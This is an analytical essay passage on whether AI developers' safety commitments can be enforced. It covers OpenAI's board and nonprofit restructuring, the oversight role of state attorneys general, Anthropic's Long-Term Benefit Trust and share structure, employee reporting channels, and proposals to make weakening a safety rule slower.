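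The board had full legal authority over the company but couldn't run it without the staff. This was an imperfect test of a safety commitment, since a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the board had not acted over product safety or the pace of development. (Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.) Still, a board that wanted to enforce a pause against the wishes of most employees would also be unable to run the company without them.

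Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's later restructuring to this episode. Investors had made some of their funding conditional on a change, and in October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit arrangement with ordinary, uncapped shares. The cap was itself a commitment, and OpenAI gave it up when keeping it would have made raising money harder.

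### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI at first planned to end the nonprofit's control as well. But American charities can't freely give away control of their assets, and state attorneys general enforce that rule. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, both investigated. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged that the company changed the plan in discussion with them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions to protect the charity's assets and prioritize safety. The two states therefore changed a decision that OpenAI had already announced. No one has shown that the nonprofit's own board has done the same.

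The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only about a quarter of the company but can still appoint and remove its directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release. OpenAI's board gave the committee the power to delay releases in September 2024, but that power rested only on the board's decision until the agreements with the states made it legally binding.

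Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition meant to keep the foundation and the company from having identical boards. Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings and receives all the safety information its directors get. The foundation's other directors can still sit on both boards, in which case they supervise themselves.

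OpenAI's signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A director therefore can't justify skipping a test by pointing to lost sales. But the clause doesn't prevent a director from arguing that the test should be skipped because humanity will be better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, since that argument appeals only to the mission.

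The attorneys general could try to stop OpenAI from undoing these arrangements. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the foundation must give them 21 days' notice before it restricts its own governance rights, and they have reserved the right to go to court. Three weeks is enough time to ask a judge to intervene. But the notice requirement does not appear to cover the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could presumably delete its rule on halting development without telling either state first. Attorneys general are also elected, and a successor may care less about the agreement than the person who negotiated it.

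OpenAI does not appear to have credited the committee with the August 2026 pause or the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, so the committee's power to halt a release remains untested in public. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The firing of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed, so Weissman's point mostly stands.

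### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees and is designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors. The number it can elect grew in stages, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it has been entitled to elect four of the seven since February 2026. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors by majority vote, so Anthropic can't simply replace one who objects to its plans.

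Electing directors is a slow way to protect a commitment. If Anthropic's trustees dislike a revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy, they can elect new directors, who must then overrule the executives. The trustees can't overrule the executives directly because Anthropic's share filing denies them authority over strategy and daily management, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out.

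The trust has also been slow to fill its seats on the board. One of its appointees, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined only in April 2026, so the trust had probably not yet appointed a majority when the board approved version 3.0 in February. Another trust appointee resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Trust appointees then held three of the six filled seats, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie.

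No public evidence shows that the trust has blocked a decision. The board consulted the trust about version 3.0, which dropped the pause commitment anyway. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or improved it in ways outsiders can't see. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. In the charter, loops found only a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

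Version 3.2 of the scaling policy gave the trust three more powers in April 2026. According to Anthropic, the trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, can approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects, and receives regular briefings. These powers should help the trustees judge what the executives tell them, but none lets the trust stop a launch. Because they are in the policy rather than the charter, Anthropic's board can remove them in the next version.

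It is harder to establish who could abolish the trust. In 2023 there were several ways to amend its terms. One let a large enough majority of stockholders do so without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). This was meant as a failsafe in case the trustees behaved badly. The loops article found no such override in the September 2026 charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

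### What the share offering changed

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it asked shareholders to approve a structure that would give its seven co-founders voting control, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The resulting structure has five kinds of shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

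| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
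| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most shareholder proposals. Outside investors can't win it without the founders' support, however many shares they buy. This protects Anthropic from the kind of investor pressure that BP faced.

That protection helps a commitment only if the founders want to keep it. Anthropic's own leaders, not its shareholders, dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, and the new structure gives those leaders more security. Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than OpenAI's on questions of safety, because they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, while OpenAI's directors must ignore those interests.

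In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Getting both groups to agree is harder than winning a board vote. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, who are among the people the trust is supposed to check, and many employees own shares that could lose value in a long pause. Stasavage's objection to extra vetoes applies here, because a second group adds little protection if it wants the same thing as the first.

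The share that gives the founders control lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Once the founders' share lapses, directors will start to serve staggered three-year terms, so an outsider would need years to replace the whole board, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. The trust would then matter much more. Its current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees with those backgrounds may be good at noticing that a company is hiding something, but they will often depend on others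 to tell them whether a threshold makes technical sense.

Creditors and suppliers can put pressure on Anthropic without holding any votes. The company has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026, according to Zinner. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, so it could survive a pause of some months. A pause of several years would be harder to survive, because the company would still owe these payments while its newest models earned nothing.

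### Employees as a check

Employees usually know first when a company skips a test, but they can act as a check only if they can talk about it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, the researcher who had quit that April, refused even though he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth.

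The journalist Kelsey Piper reported these terms in Vox. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about them. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. It said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, but the threat of doing so can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. In the earlier model of when a company keeps a pledge, such an agreement lowers d, the chance that outsiders notice a broken pledge.

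Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would stop. It has since built a channel for employees to report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and adopted a policy against retaliation. In March 2026 it published an expanded version that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. This is useful because an employee who isn't sure a rule covers a particular test may not want to file a formal complaint against a colleague.

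These channels cover breaches of the current safety policy. Anthropic updated its reporting policy to match version 3.0, so an employee who thinks the company should not have withdrawn the pause commitment has no violation to report. The company can also rewrite the reporting policy, although California law separately protects certain employees who report dangers to the authorities.

An employee whose objections fail can resign, but resigning often achieves little. The employee loses a salary, access to information and any say in later decisions, and the company can hire a replacement who objects less. Leike's resignation did not get OpenAI's safety researchers more chips, and the few who resigned from Google in 2026 achieved less than the thousands who had petitioned it in 2018.

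The number of employees who protest together seems to matter more than their seniority, but safety advocates can't count on a large group of staff to side with them. In the largest revolt so far, in November 2023, OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back the chief executive whom the board had removed.

### Safeguards that developers have barely tried

A developer could ring-fence resources for safety research, which means reserving them for that purpose alone, to prevent the kind of shortage that OpenAI's superalignment team faced. Larkfield might sign a four-year contract with a cloud company that reserves 2,000 chips for safety research and sends any unused chips to university researchers. Its managers would then gain nothing by refusing the safety researchers' requests. The contract would need to define safety research narrowly, or Larkfield could count work such as making its chatbot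 more polite. The main drawback is waste, since the chips stay reserved even if the research stops being useful.

Outside auditors could have fixed terms for a similar reason. If Larkfield can dismiss its auditor after a critical report, the auditor has a reason to soften its findings. A single three-year term, paid in advance, with dismissal only for misconduct, would remove most of that pressure, but not all, because the auditor may hope for other work from Larkfield later. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy provides some independence by requiring the trust to approve the reviewers, but Anthropic still selects them.

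A third device is a waiting period before a weakened rule takes effect. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a general election between the two votes. A company could instead wait 90 days, which would give employees, customers and regulators time to read the new text and object. The old rule would apply in the meantime, so the company couldn't weaken it in time for a launch the following week.

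The fourth is to require special approval only for changes that weaken a commitment. Larkfield's managers could tighten the virus rule in an afternoon, but to loosen it they would need either the consent of people with no stake in the launch or a two-thirds vote of the board.

These amendment procedures need the same protection as the commitments they guard. If an ordinary board vote can repeal the 90-day delay, Larkfield can repeal it and then weaken the virus rule immediately. To prevent this, the company would have to put the procedure in its charter or in a contract with someone who could refuse to release the company from it. No amendment procedure prevents a company from keeping the text of a commitment and interpreting it more narrowly.

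### A 90-day delay in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in a footnote, so that it required protection against fewer insiders. The company released Claude Opus 4 eight days later. If its charter had required a 90-day delay and the trust's approval before any weakening took effect, the earlier standard would still have applied when the model was released.

The new footnote could not have applied before 12 August. On 22 May, Anthropic would still have had to meet the old wording, which left it three options:

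- It could have improved its security until it could stop the insiders that the old wording covered.
- It could have held Claude Opus 4 back for up to 82 days and released it on 12 August, if the trust had approved the change by then.
- It could have argued that the model didn't need ASL-3 at all.

The last option would have been the most worrying. Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution, and if doing so had meant losing 82 days of sales, the company would have had a strong reason to decide that its test results were reassuring. A delay rule therefore works much better if someone independent decides, or at least reviews, whether a model has crossed a threshold.

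Anthropic would have needed to propose the new wording by 21 February to release under it on 22 May. That would have given outsiders time to discuss the change before the launch depended on it.

The delay alone would have postponed the change until August, since Anthropic could have announced it and waited, but the trust could have stopped it. The trustees might have asked how many employees could copy the model's weights and what it would have cost to meet the old wording. Anthropic's argument that misuse was a bigger danger than theft was reasonable, and the trustees might well have accepted it, perhaps with a narrower exception for the few staff who run the servers. The public would then have had the judgement of people who gained nothing from the launch.

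If the trustees had taken the full 90 days to approve a sensible change, the 82-day delay would have been a serious drawback. Amodei called a six-week training delay very substantial in 2026, and this one would have been nearly twice as long. The rule could let the trustees shorten the wait when a delay would do more harm than good, provided they publish their reasons.

### Could a commitment become too hard to change?

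If a rule is very hard to loosen, a developer may be unable to correct mistakes in it. Larkfield's outside laboratory might close, leaving nobody qualified to run the promised test, or researchers might discover that the test teaches the model something dangerous. Karnofsky argues that developers know too little to choose binding commitments wisely. His argument is strongest for rules like these, because a bad commitment does more harm when it is harder to change.

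A company can partly address this by making its rules easier to tighten than to loosen, so that it can fix a rule that is too weak immediately. For rules that are mistaken in other ways, it could borrow from the US Clean Water Act, which generally forbids regulators to renew a factory's pollution permit with weaker limits but makes exceptions for technical mistakes and for information that regulators didn't have when they wrote the permit. Larkfield could adopt similar exceptions, but an independent body would have to decide whether they apply, because a company under pressure could easily find new information to justify weakening a rule.

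If a commitment is easy to tighten but hard to loosen, a mistaken tightening is hard to remove. California needs a two-thirds vote in each house of its legislature to raise taxes but only a simple majority to cut them, so legislators who regret a tax cut may be unable to reverse it. Larkfield could make each tightening temporary at first and give it full protection only after, say, six months of use.

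Someone also has to decide which changes count as loosening. Many revisions loosen a rule in some ways and tighten it in others, like Anthropic's change to its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. If Larkfield's managers decide which changes are loosenings, they will tend to describe loosenings as clarifications. It would be safer to send every change through the slow procedure unless the independent body agrees that it only tightens the rule.

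Managers who know that a promise will be hard to withdraw may also promise less, as they do when a law makes their promises enforceable. A developer could limit this by giving the strongest protection to very few promises. Larkfield might make it very hard to drop its promise not to release, without adequate safeguards, a model that could help someone make a virus, while leaving its scientists free to change the test, the laboratory and the passing score whenever they find something better. But managers could weaken the promise most easily by changing the passing score, so the independent body would need to see those changes too.
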